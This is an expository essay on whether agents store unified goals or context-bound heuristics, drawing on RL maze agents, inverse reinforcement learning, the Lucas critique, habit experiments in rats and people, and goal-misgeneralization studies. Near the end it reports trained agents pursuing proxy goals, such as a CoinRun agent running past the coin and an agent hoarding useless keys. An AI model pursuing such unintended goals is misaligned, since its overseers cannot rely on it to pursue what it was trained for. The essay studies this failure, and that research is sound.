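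An engineer can give the successor agent the goal by setting R(bell) to 1 and every other reward to 0. But at the fork, the agent predicts that it will go to the water once it is in room B, so it expects no bell in either direction and has no preference. If it happens to turn right, it reaches room B, where its forecast for the side door includes the bell, and it acts competently from there. If the bell had hung beside the water, where the agent used to go, the agent would have had no trouble reaching it.

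| | The food becomes worthless | The rooms' contents change places | The goal becomes the bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct rule** | Goes left as before | Goes left as before | Has to relearn |
| **Cached values** | Goes left as before | Goes left as before | Has to relearn |
| **Successor representation** | Adapts at once | Goes left as before | Adapts only where its old habits would lead to the bell |
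| **Planner** | Adapts at once | Adapts at once | Adapts at once |

A devaluation test checks whether an agent keeps working for an outcome that has been made worthless. Psychologists have used it on animals for decades. The table shows why passing the test is weaker evidence for a planner than it may seem. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to behavioural therapy, uses the same contrasts to predict what a person will do after losing interest in a reward. Someone with cached values should change only after experiencing the devalued outcome, while someone with a successor representation should change immediately in well-practised sequences but not in recently altered ones.

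### Options as a picture of a heuristic

All four agents store one kind of thing throughout. Options, the learned routines that anticipated parts of shard theory, give a formal picture of a single heuristic. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define an option as a triple:

option = ⟨I, π, β⟩

I is the set of states in which the option can start, π is the policy that selects actions while the option runs, and β gives the probability that the option stops in each state. In an option for opening a door, I contains the states in which a door is present, π selects the actions of reaching for, grasping and turning the knob, and β makes the option stop once the door is open.

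The starting set also limits what the agent has to learn. Sutton and colleagues give the example of a robot with a routine for docking at its battery charger. If the routine can start only when the charger is in sight, its policy need not cover any other state. The robot may dock perfectly from across the room but be unable to dock from the corridor, even though its docking skill is intact, because the skill never covered the corridor.

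Options also make an agent's behaviour depend on more than its present situation. A robot may move differently from the same spot depending on whether it has started to dock or to open a door, because it continues with its current option until that option ends. An observer who recorded only positions and movements would think the robot inconsistent.

An option is a poor match for a heuristic in two ways. An option either can or cannot start in a given state, while a heuristic's influence can vary by degree with the situation. Options also do not compete for control, because a separate policy chooses among those available. That policy could be a planner. Sutton and colleagues show that an agent can predict the outcome of a whole option and plan with it as if it were a single action. Such an agent would have bundled skills, but the planner choosing among them would be factored. An engineer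 could redirect the agent to any goal that some sequence of its options would reach, but could not make it do anything for which it had no option.

### How people respond to the same changes

In 2017, Momennejad and colleagues tested people on the first two changes from the fork. In their first experiment, 58 people each played 20 short games. In each game, they first watched two sequences of three pictures, each sequence leading to a different reward, and then rated which starting picture they preferred.

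The participants next saw the sequences again, starting from the second picture. In eight of the games, the rewards at the end were swapped. In another eight, the rewards stayed with their pictures, but each second picture now led to the other sequence's third picture. Either way, the starting picture that had been worse was now better. In the remaining four games, nothing changed. The participants then rated the starting pictures again, without having seen them since the change.

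An agent with cached values would keep its old preference after both changes, and a planner would reverse it equally after both. People shifted their preference after both changes, but significantly more when the rewards had moved than when the links had moved (t = 2.89, p < 0.01), which matches neither pattern. A pure successor representation doesn't fit either, because the shift after the links moved was still far larger than in the unchanged games (t = 9.05, p < 0.001). A mixture of a successor representation and a planner fitted best. People also took longer to respond after the links moved, as expected if they sometimes had to correct a stored forecast by slower calculation.

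A simpler explanation is that people plan but find links harder to learn than rewards. The second experiment tested this with a game about choosing a route through the rooms of a castle, using data from the 88 of 115 online participants who had learned the routes. It added a condition like the bell behind the side door. The experimenters raised the reward in a final room that participants had learned to avoid, which changed the best choice in an earlier room. Participants had to learn only about a reward, but a stored forecast of their own route would now mislead them. They did about as badly as when the links changed. The odds of switching to the better first move were about 2.2 times as high after a simple change of reward as after a change of links, and about 1.9 times as high as in the new condition.

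These worlds were tiny, with routes of two or three steps. The weight of each part of the mixture was a free parameter, so the mixture could have fitted a gap of almost any size, but not one in which people adapted better to new links than to new rewards. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024), a later study of the same task, notes that researchers had traditionally treated both changes as tests of planning. The results suggest that people can change what they pursue more easily than their expectations of where their actions lead.

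### Where the predictions differ

The four agents suggest what to look for in larger agents, when nobody knows what those agents have stored. The two models' predictions differ on four points.

| | Factored model | Bundled model |
|---|---|---|
| **What the agent pursues in new situations** | One goal everywhere, even if it is the wrong one | Different things in different contexts |
| **What happens to its skill when its goal changes** | The skill serves the new goal at once | The agent has to relearn much of the skill |
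| **How it chooses between things it values** | At a stable rate of exchange | Nearness and visible cues sway the choice |
| **How it loses competence in unfamiliar situations** | Gradually, and for all goals alike | In patches, depending on which heuristics apply |

A mouse whose only goal is to reach the corner should ignore even cheese right beside it, but a mouse with one heuristic for the corner and another for cheese should turn aside to get the cheese. Both models make the same prediction when the cheese is far away, so an experimenter who tested only those mazes could not tell which model is right.

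In trade-offs, a planner may also prefer what is near. Suppose it values food at 1 and water at 0.5, and discounts each step by a factor of 0.9. Food three steps away is worth 0.9³ = 0.73 and water one step away is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the planner goes for the food. If both are ten steps further away, both values shrink by the same factor and it still chooses the food. Adding the same distance to both can never reverse its choice. No fixed discount of this form can explain an agent that chooses the food when both are far away but the water when both are close.

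Competence is harder to use as a test, since planners can fail abruptly too. A planner that doesn't know a door has been locked may walk into it repeatedly. A better test is whether failures carry over from one goal to another. A planner uses one transition model for all its goals, so if it doesn't know about a new passage, it should miss it whether it is looking for food or water. An agent with separate heuristics could use the passage when looking for food but overlook it when looking for water.

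Some agents fit neither model. The successor agent resembles the factored model in that it could take a new goal, but resembles the bundled model in that it kept its old forecasts. An agent could also have stable preferences and patchy skills.

### Why behaviour in training cannot settle the matter

All four agents turn left at the fork every time in training, so their training records are identical. A longer record would not distinguish them, because they differ only in what they would do in situations that never came up.

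Even someone who knew that the agent was a perfect planner could not recover its goal from this record. Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result that an expert's behaviour determines the reward only up to a quantity Φ that depends on the state. With no discounting, one can replace the reward r for moving from s to s′ with

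r′(s, s′) = r(s, s′) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

and the best policy stays the same. At the fork, let Φ be 1 in room A and 0 everywhere else. Entering room A now earns 1 and eating the food there earns 1 − 1 = 0, so the total for going left is still 1. The first reward function looks like a desire for food and the second like a desire to be in room A. Read as goals, they would lead to different behaviour if someone moved the food, but in training the agent never got one without the other.

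Economists have the same difficulty when they infer preferences from choices, and they usually deal with it by assuming something about the chooser. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they commonly assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, or that the reward is already known. In tennis, for example, a researcher can assume that a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing, then work out what the server believes about each kind of serve.

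The same review also reports the more hopeful result that some predictions about new situations hold whichever candidate reward is correct. For example, if someone blocks the left passage, the agent at the fork will go right whether it wanted the food or the room, so an observer can safely predict its choice without knowing what it wants.

### One policy, many goals

Observing the agent in every possible situation would show whether it seeks food or room A, but it would not identify a unique reward function unless the observer independently knew how well the agent plans. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat a planner as any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, including all of the agent's biases and mistakes. They prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns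 that reward function into that policy. Their one-line proof uses the planner that returns that policy whatever the reward.

The agent at the fork fits at least five pairs. The table's last column shows what each pair would imply if someone could replace the original reward with "1 for drinking water, 0 for everything else".

| Planner | Original reward | With the new reward, at the fork |
|---|---|---|
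| Does what this agent does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Goes left |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action this agent takes | Has no preference |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action this agent takes | Has no preference |
| Looks ahead for the best outcome | 1 for food, 0.5 for water | Goes right |
| Looks ahead for the worst outcome | −1 for food, −0.5 for water | Goes left |

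Armstrong and Mindermann find that the odd pairs can't be ruled out as more complicated, where complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a pair. A program for any of the first three pairs needs little beyond the policy itself, so these are among the simplest possible pairs. The fifth pair is the fourth with two minus signs added, so its program is hardly any longer.

They also argue that the pair most people would consider correct for a human is probably complicated, because it has to describe human irrationality in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what people want would have to count this as a bias and give its size for each product. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and even the results about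 short programs assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

People routinely work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simple explanations, that they could not have learned from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as a sensible desire or a reasonable attempt to satisfy it.

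The result limits what behaviour can show, but it doesn't make the factored and bundled models equivalent. All five pairs give the same predictions for the agent as it stands, but different predictions for what it would do with a different reward. Someone who can alter part of a network may be able to test these predictions. Experimenters have tried to retarget maze-solving networks in this way.

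### Rules that fail under a new regime

A description of an agent as a set of responses to situations may fit its past behaviour well and still fail when conditions change. Economists know this problem from Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), which criticized how governments used statistical models of the economy. These models contained equations for how much people would spend or invest, with parameters fitted to past data. To predict the effect of a new policy, economists changed the policy variables and kept the parameters the same.

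Lucas objected that the parameters describe people's decisions, which depend on what people expect. A new policy changes what they expect, so it changes the parameters too. One of his examples was a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. An existing model had estimated its effect by assuming companies would treat any credit as permanent. But governments often introduced such credits as a temporary stimulus, and a company that expects a credit to disappear has a strong reason to buy now. Lucas calculated that a credit that was usually absent for five years and then lasted for one could have about 4.5 times the effect the standard method predicted.

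A model could forecast accurately and still have this problem. Forecasters kept adjusting its parameters to recent data, which made predictions for the next few months good but gave no basis for predictions about new policies. How far the parameters would move depends on the change, and sometimes they would hardly move.

The people in Lucas's examples are close to the factored model. They have stable aims and work out again how to achieve them when conditions change, which is why the fitted equations fail. An observer who describes a planner as a list of habits will make wrong predictions for the same reason. If the agent does consist of habits, the fitted list should keep working after the change, at least until the agent has had time to learn. One can therefore test which model fits by checking whether old responses persist after the agent hears of a change. In Lucas's account, this test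 works only if the agent has understood the change, because people who gradually learn of a new policy will respond in ways that are hard to predict.

### Whether anyone can measure goal-directedness

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goal-directedness can be measured objectively, partly because behavioural measures give strange results in some cases. They imagine a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a measure that compares behaviour with the best possible pursuit of a goal can't distinguish aimless wandering from a determined search. A stone with the goal of getting cheese would also score as pursuing it optimally, since it can only stay put.

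They consider these cases fixable. Everitt and colleagues (2025) propose measuring what an agent can do, then measuring how fully it uses that ability for a given task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that language models' goal-directedness, measured this way, differs from their performance and generalizes across tasks.

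Rajcic and Søgaard consider granularity a more serious problem. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece or any piece, now or later, or may only want to stop being hungry. One can always add another condition to a goal, and they see no general way to decide which version is right. They also say that an agent's goal may lie partly outside the agent. A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without any internal representation of cheese.

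Researchers tried to read goals directly from networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They infer that networks do not encode goals directly, since very different weights can serve the same goal.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because a network that sorts points into two groups doesn't have a goal in the way a mouse does, and raw weights are hard to interpret. Researchers can also examine one network's internal activity while it runs, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* does.

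Granularity is less of an obstacle to narrow comparisons. Experimenters can put a lemon in the maze to learn whether the mouse wants cheese or anything yellow. They will always leave some finer distinction untested, so their answer will be relative to the alternatives they compared. But if the mouse goes to the lemon, that is still a fact about how it behaves given those alternatives. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to a modest view of this kind, in which measures of goal-directedness are useful tools as long as researchers state their assumptions.

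Those assumptions can be demanding. Behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent sees everything relevant, pursues its goal optimally and generalizes perfectly, and if the experimenter can design new environments for it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes these conditions as unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

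### Fixing the predictions in advance

Either model can be made to fit any behaviour. If an agent that seemed to want food goes for water when water is near, a defender of the factored model can say that its goal was always "food, unless water is near". In the extreme case, the agent's goal is to do whatever it does, which is the second pair in the table of planners. A defender of the bundled model can just as easily add a heuristic for each new observation, including one for planning if the agent turns out to plan.

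An agent that meets ten junctions, each with two exits, could behave in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. A theory that allows a separate heuristic for each junction fits all of them, so fitting the agent's behaviour is no evidence for it. A theory that the agent is heading for one of 25 squares by the shortest route fits at most 25, if the shortest routes are unique. If the agent's behaviour is one of those 25, that is evidence for a single goal, because a match by chance would be very unlikely. The goal theory loses this advantage if it allows exceptions at any junction, because it then also fits all 1,024.

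A fair test therefore requires both sides to commit to their assumptions before anyone sees the results. A proponent of the bundled model would have to derive the heuristics, their triggers and their rough strengths from the agent's training record. A proponent of the factored model would have to specify the agent's goal and beliefs and keep to them in every environment. Both would also have to agree on what the agent treats as a state, since at the fork that alone determined whether the successor agent adapted to the swap.

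Someone who thinks the agent at the fork is planning should predict that it will go right after the food becomes worthless, after the rooms' contents change places, and after the goal becomes the bell. Someone who thinks it has a habit should predict that it will go left after the first two changes, and that each time it will recover slowly, starting only when it walks the route again. If it goes right when the food loses its value but left when the contents move, both predictions were wrong.

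## Habits in animals and people

At the fork, the agents that relied on a direct rule or on cached values kept turning left after the food there became worthless. Psychologists have put rats and people in much the same position, and they usually call the behavior a habit if it continues. But they also use the word more broadly, and only some of the things they call habits involve wanting something.

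### Three meanings of "habit"

On the simplest account, people form a habit by repeating an action in the same situation, whether or not it brings them anything good. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues trace this idea back to William James and other early psychologists, and point out that it conflicts with the common practice of modelling habits as a product of reward. A minimal version keeps a strength H, between 0 and 1, for each action in each situation. After every choice, the strengths change by a fraction α:

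H(chosen action) ← H + α(1 − H)

H(any other action) ← H − αH

The rule doesn't include reward. If α is 0.1, ten left turns in a row raise the strength of "go left" from 0 to 0.65.

On another account, a habit depends on a cached value, like those of the agent at the fork. Both accounts predict that a rat will still go left just after the food becomes worthless. If it keeps going left, the cached value falls with each unrewarded trip until the rat turns right, whereas a habit built on repetition gets stronger, so something else would have to stop it.

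Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, separately varied how often people performed an action and how much it earned them. The more often people had chosen an action during training, the stronger their habit was at test, and this kind of habit had little relation to value-based measures. This favours the view that habits form through repetition, though reward may still play a part. The editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes a common compromise, in which repetition links a situation to a response and reward affects how fast the link grows.

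A habit built on repetition is a skill with no motive, since someone can carry it out without wanting anything from it. A cached value is closer to a motive because it makes one action more attractive than another, but it attaches to the action rather than to an outcome. For example, a rat can have a high value for "go left" without expecting food.

The third account does include a motive. Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, credits it to Robert Woodworth, who in 1918 distinguished mechanisms (ways of getting something done) from drives (what sets mechanisms going). Woodworth argued that a mechanism could become a drive, so that people come to want something for its own sake that they first did as a means. John Dewey's *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922) also treats habit as a kind of wanting. In a passage quoted in *Dewey on habits* (2012), habit means "standing predilections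 and aversions" and a sensitivity to certain stimuli, rather than the mere recurrence of acts. Dewey even equated habit with will.

### When a means becomes an end

Allport called this change functional autonomy. A sailor first goes to sea to earn a living, later becomes a wealthy banker, and still longs for the sea. A craftsman does careful work to keep customers, and later can't bring himself to do a slipshod job even when careful work loses him money. In each case the new motive came from the original one but no longer depends on it.

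Allport's theory that mechanisms turn into drives seems close to the bundled model, because the motive grows out of practising a skill. The psychologist William McDougall objected that the most practised skills should then have the most driving force, yet hardly anyone walks or gets dressed for the sake of it. Allport accepted this and amended his theory so that a skill provides its own motive only while it is incomplete. A child learning to walk will walk for the sake of walking, and a new driver is eager to drive. Once the skill is automatic, people use it only to serve some other motive. Interests such as science or art last because nobody ever perfects them.

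With this amendment, many bundles are temporary. A learner's urge and ability to drive develop together, but an experienced driver keeps the ability without the urge, and can use it to get to work or to the beach. The factored model describes this kind of skill, which can serve any destination.

The sailor's case also fits the bundled model less well than it first appears. The sailor is now a banker, and nothing in a bank resembles the situations in which his longing for the sea formed, yet Allport says such a longing can grow stronger with distance. He can also satisfy it by buying a yacht, which takes a banker's skills rather than a sailor's. Allport thought that motives select the stimuli people respond to, and he saw it as an advantage of his theory that it "dethrones the stimulus".

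Most of Allport's evidence is anecdotal, and some of the rest has a simpler explanation. Rats that learned a task when hungry often performed it when fully fed, and rats that had learned a long route to food kept using it for a while after learning a shorter one. Allport took these as signs of self-sustaining motives, but a habit with no motive would produce the same behaviour. Allport also cites other psychologists' experiments on interrupted tasks, which are more convincing. People returned to a task after an experimenter interrupted them, even against considerable opposition. Getting round an obstacle takes more than repeating a practised movement, so these people seemed to want to finish.

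### Making the food worthless

Adams and Dickinson devised the standard devaluation test to find out whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the test, in which a hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The rat may be pressing to get the food or simply because it is in the chamber with the lever, and its behavior would look the same either way.

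Next, the experimenters make the pellets worthless to the rat while keeping it away from the lever. They may let it eat as many pellets as it wants in its home cage, or give it lithium chloride so that it associates them with nausea. Then they return it to the chamber, count its presses, and compare them with presses for food that still has value.

During this last stage, the lever delivers nothing. If it delivered pellets, the rat could learn directly that pressing now led to something unpleasant, and even a rat with a habit would gradually stop. Without pellets, a rat that presses less for the worthless food must be combining two facts it learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that the pellets are no longer any good. So its pressing can't be caused only by a direct rule or a cached value. The result doesn't show that the rat plans step by step, since the agent with a successor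 representation also passed this test at the fork.

After moderate training, rats press a lever less for food they no longer want than for food they still want, but after extensive training they keep pressing for the unwanted food. The usual explanation, given in *Hierarchical Action Control*, is that the rat's behaviour is at first guided by its knowledge that pressing produces pellets. With practice, a direct association between the situation and the response strengthens until it has more influence than that knowledge. Studies of rodents with damage to particular brain regions suggest that separate brain systems support these two kinds of control.

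Habit formation depends on more than the amount of practice. De Wit and colleagues cite an experiment in which rats had a choice between two responses throughout training. After extensive training, these rats still took account of the food's value. Rats also form habits more readily when food becomes available after a certain time than when it arrives after a certain number of presses.

The test also can't show whether a rat keeps pressing because it has a strong habit or because it is bad at using what it knows about the outcome, since its presses are the same in both cases. This becomes a serious problem when researchers try to explain why people fail the test.

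### Trying to overtrain people

People pass the devaluation test after a little training. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes a study by Valentin and colleagues in which people learned two actions, each of which earned a different food, and then ate one of the foods until they would eat no more of it. Afterwards, they chose the action that earned that food less often.

In 2009, Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty reported that longer training could make people keep working for a snack they were tired of. Their 31 participants learned that pressing one key could earn them a snack when they saw a certain abstract image, and that pressing another key could earn them a different snack when they saw a second image. Sixteen trained for one day and fifteen for three. Each then ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Afterward, the people who had trained for one day pressed less for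 that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing.

De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce a similar effect, with 304 people in all. In the last two attempts, they copied Tricomi's procedure closely.

| What people did | People | Shorter training | Longer training | How an outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed pedals to avoid shocks to the wrists | 74 | 2 trials per cue | 33 trials per cue | Experimenters disconnected one wrist's electrodes |
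| Pressed pedals to avoid unpleasant noises | 72 | 4 trials per cue | 48 or 96 trials per cue | Experimenters removed one earpiece |
| Pressed keys to earn coins | 43 | 32 trials per cue | 160 trials per cue | A "stock market crash" made some coins cost points |
| Pressed keys to earn snacks, in New York | 64 | 1 day, about 1,900 presses | 3 days, about 8,600 presses | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |
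| Pressed keys to earn snacks, in Amsterdam | 51 | 1 day, about 2,100 presses | 3 days, about 11,400 presses | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |

In all five experiments, people responded less for the outcome that had lost its value, and longer training didn't reliably change this. In the shock experiment, responses fell by 74% for the disconnected wrist and by 2% for the other. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of training (p = 0.062), but the people with the most training were no less flexible than those with the least. In New York, the three-day group cut its pressing for the unwanted snack by 0.40 presses a second and the one-day group by 0.24. The difference was not significant, and if longer training had made the pressing more habitual, the three-day group would have cut back less than the one-day group.

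Three days may be too short to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, with a range from 18 to 254. Such slow learning would explain their own results but makes Tricomi's harder to understand. They also note that Tricomi's participants did the task inside a brain scanner, which is noisy and possibly stressful, and that stress might have weakened people's control over their habits.

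Later work has made this explanation less likely. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) reviews two further attempts, one by Pool and colleagues at several laboratories and one by Gera and colleagues with a scanner. Neither found an effect of training length, but in both, most people failed to adjust to the loss of value after either amount of training. Both teams concluded that the task produces habits so readily that one day of training is enough.

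Vázquez-Millán and colleagues doubt this. Even if habits formed within a day, three days of practice should strengthen them. They suspect many participants still wanted the food. Nobody had to eat the snacks during the test, so people who felt full might have kept earning them for later, or pressed keys because they had nothing else to do.

To check, they ran the task with money. Their 107 participants pressed keys to collect gold bars and diamonds, which both added to their pay, and then learned that every further gold bar would reduce it. Training length again had no effect, but this time most people changed their behaviour. Those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the announcement, judging by how pleasant they later rated gold and diamonds. When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the data from Pool and Gera, they found that people's apparent habits there also depended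 on how much the food had lost its appeal.

This is good evidence that a person who keeps pressing in such tasks often still wants the outcome. It doesn't show that the others had no habit, because the prospect of losing money may have given them a reason to suppress one. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, a review by Eder and Dignath (2019), supports the same conclusion. In the tasks they reviewed, a cue linked to a reward prompted people to act for that reward. Making the reward somewhat less attractive didn't change this tendency, but making it completely worthless disrupted it.

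### Too little time to choose

If people usually suppress their habits, the habits should show when there is no time to suppress them. Hardwick and colleagues tested this in 2019, in an experiment that *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes. People learned which of four keys to press for each of four images. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, and another for about 40 trials. Both groups then learned that the keys for two of the images had been swapped.

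The experimenters controlled how long people had to respond. Participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth, and the image appeared at an unpredictable moment before then. When it appeared late, people with four days of practice pressed the old key more often than people with little practice. When they had more than 600 milliseconds to respond, the two groups did equally well. Long practice had therefore produced a stronger tendency to press the old key, which a devaluation test without time pressure would probably have missed.

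However, Hardwick's test changed only which key was correct. People still wanted to press the correct key, so no outcome had become worthless. The results show that a well-practised response can start before a person's current knowledge influences it, but not that people keep working for an outcome they no longer want.

Rafei, Suddell and colleagues compared the two situations in *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026). Participants helped a character called Sam, who liked meeting people and spending time in nature. They learned which of four organisations Sam should phone and which to visit by bicycle, and practised this for 1,440 trials over six sessions. Then 28 of them learned that two organisations had switched to the other method of contact. Another 29 learned that Sam was bored with either people or nature, and that they should no longer respond to the organisations that provided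 it. Everyone had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare each response.

Under time pressure, people went back to their old responses when an organisation's method of contact had changed. With less than half a second to respond, they chose correctly on 64% of trials for organisations that had switched and 89% for those that hadn't. The second figure shows that they weren't just guessing. With more than 1.1 seconds, they gave the old response about 28 percentage points less often.

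Time pressure had little effect when Sam had lost interest. Even with less than half a second, people held back on about 83% of the trials where they should. Rafei and colleagues measured habit in this group as

1 − (share of presses for the valued outcome − share of presses for the devalued outcome)

which is 0 for someone who always presses for the one and never for the other, and 1 for someone who makes no distinction. The average fell only from 0.38 to 0.32 as people got more time. A corresponding index for the other group fell from 0.50 to 0.10.

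Part of the reason may be that the correct response to a devalued outcome was to do nothing. People also failed to respond on about a fifth of the most rushed trials even when the outcome was still valuable. Time pressure could therefore weaken people's control over a habit while also making them less likely to respond at all.

The participants also forgot some of what they had learned about outcomes. They could say which organisation led to people and which to nature 93% of the time at the start, but only 79% of the time after six sessions. There were signs that those who remembered less also distinguished less between valued and devalued outcomes. Someone who has forgotten what an action leads to will keep doing it after the outcome loses its value, and in a devaluation test this looks like a habit.

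### Stale popcorn and hidden goals

People have practised their everyday habits far more than any experiment allows. In 2011, Neal and colleagues gave people stale popcorn. In a cinema, those who usually ate popcorn there kept eating it, while those without the habit stopped. De Wit and colleagues report that the strength of people's popcorn habit predicted how much stale popcorn they ate in a cinema, but not in a meeting room. The popcorn was just as bad in both places, so the setting seems to have triggered the eating, as one would expect from contextual activation.

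Jan De Houwer offers another explanation in *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research*. Perhaps regular popcorn eaters feel that a film isn't complete without popcorn. If so, eating it serves a goal they still have, and they put up with the taste. This would also explain the result in the meeting room, where there is no cinema experience to complete. De Houwer acknowledges that nobody has established whether regular eaters have this goal. One could test this by telling them the popcorn is stale. Someone who wants the full cinema experience should keep eating, while someone acting from habit would probably stop.

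The same difficulty affects any test in which people eat a food until they are sick of it. *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* lists some of the reasons a person might have for eating popcorn, including the smell, the sound of chewing, the company of other popcorn lovers and having something to do, and few of these go away when the person is full. More broadly, according to *Associations do not energize behavior*, Kruglanski and Szumowska reviewed claims of purposeless habits in animals and people and concluded that goals had been driving the behaviour all along.

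Wood and Neal (2007), in *A new look at habits and the habit-goal interface*, defended the opposite view. They hold that people gradually associate a response with features of the setting where they perform it, such as the place or the preceding action. Once the association is strong, perceiving the setting triggers the response, and no goal is needed.

Hidden goals plausibly explain much of the popcorn eating and key pressing, but they explain Hardwick's results poorly. Hardwick's participants knew the new keys and used them when they had time, and it's hard to think of anything they wanted that the old key would have given them. One possible answer is that a goal still has to be active for a habit to operate, and *Associations do not energize behavior* cites experiments by Aarts and Dijksterhuis that support this. On this view, the wish to press the right key sets off the old response.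 That may well be true, but then the goal only gets the person to press something, and past practice determines which key.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as goal-driven. Nearly all human habits may qualify if a goal only has to start the behaviour. But if the goal must also select each action based on what it will now achieve, Hardwick's participants were not goal-driven when they pressed the old key.

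### How goals and habits work together

*Actions, Action Sequences and Habits* proposes a way for goal-directed choice and habit to operate at once. A person or animal chooses a whole sequence of actions because of what it leads to, much as a planner chooses among options, and then carries it out without evaluating each step. Conflict arises if a later step turns out to be wrong, because the person has to recognize the mistake quickly enough to interrupt the sequence. For example, someone driving to the shops on a Saturday may take the turning for the office because both routes begin the same way.

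Habitual and goal-directed control clearly both exist in rats and people. Long training shifts the balance towards habit in rats, but attempts to show this in people with devaluation tests have mostly failed. The best evidence that long practice matters in people comes from experiments that give them very little time to respond. The setting matters too, unless the popcorn eaters ate because they wanted the full cinema experience. The 2024 meta-analysis *Bad habits–good goals?* also notes that habits are hard to induce in laboratory tasks, and places each response on a continuum between habitual and goal-directed control.

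These findings only partly support the bundled model. A rat that presses for food it no longer wants has a skill tied to a situation, but its pressing doesn't show that it also has a motive tied to that situation. A moderately trained rat that stops pressing can evidently change how much it wants the food without relearning what the lever does, which is closer to the factored model.

Finding motives that depend on a setting requires looking at what people want there as well as what they do. *The Role of Habits and Motivation in Human Drug Addiction* gives the hypothetical example of a patient who has not had a drink for months and visits an old drinking companion. In the friend's kitchen, the patient suddenly notices that he is walking to the fridge for a beer. He may be doing this out of habit, with no craving at all, as people wash their hands after using the toilet. Or the house may have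 brought back a craving that is leading him to the fridge. An observer could tell the difference if the fridge were empty. A patient with only the movement habit would have no reason to go further, but one with a craving might go out and buy beer.

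## Maze agents that pursue different goals in different places

It is easier to test whether a game-playing network pursues different goals in different places than to test this in a person. Researchers know every reward the network received in training, whereas nobody can list every reward that led a person to want a beer. Researchers can also put the network's targets wherever they like and alter its internal state while it runs.

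Langosco and colleagues trained several such networks besides the mouse that ran to the top-right corner. Each network trained for 200 million moves on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the intended goal was paired with something else. The experimenters then separated the two.

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, a game of obstacles and enemies | The coin was at the right-hand end | The coin was in a random place | Usually ran past the coin to the end |
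| A maze with a yellow line | The yellow line was the target | There was a yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials |
| Keys and chests, where each chest uses up a key and earns a reward | There were twice as many chests as keys | There were twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

Coins had some influence on the CoinRun agent. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and their agent missed it less often. It may have been pulled weakly towards coins and strongly to the right, like the mouse at the junction with its two weights.

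The third agent's behaviour is harder to describe as the pursuit of one goal. In training, keys were scarce and every key could open a chest. In the test, half the keys were useless, and collecting them only delayed the reward. Sometimes the agent even tried to reach the keys it already held, which the game displays in the top-right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode doing this while a chest remained unopened. An agent whose goal was to open chests would not do this, and neither would one whose gowas to collect as many keys as possible, unless it failed to recognize that it already had these. A heuristic triggered by the sight of a key would produce this mistake.

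The CoinRun agent's actor and critic were able to disagree about the end wall because the critic guides the actor only during training. After training, the actor chooses moves without the critic, so the two can agree in every training level and still disagree in a new one.

### Whether a goal or a fixed rule explains a path

Langosco and colleagues describe these agents as pursuing the wrong goals. Their formal test for whether a system pursues a goal comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which counts a system as an agent to the extent that a goal predicts its behaviour better than a direct rule from inputs to outputs. A falling stone is a device on this test, because physics predicts the curve of its path and a wish to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat the room when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near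 the set temperature" are about equally simple.

The calculation allows for mistakes by assuming that a goal-seeking agent makes the best move for its goal with probability 1 − ε, and it averages over every ε from 0 to 1. Suppose a path has ten moves, and at each step exactly one of the four possible moves is best. Given that goal, the path has a probability of 1/11 if every move is the best one and 1/330 if one move is a mistake. Random movement would produce any particular ten-move path with a probability of about one in a million, so even an imperfect route to a target is strong evidence against random movement.

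The rival explanation is a rule that chooses each move based only on the type of square directly ahead and the previous move. Six types of square and four possible previous moves make 24 situations, so there are 4²⁴ possible rules, or about 280 trillion. Some of these rules produce orderly behaviour, such as following a wall.

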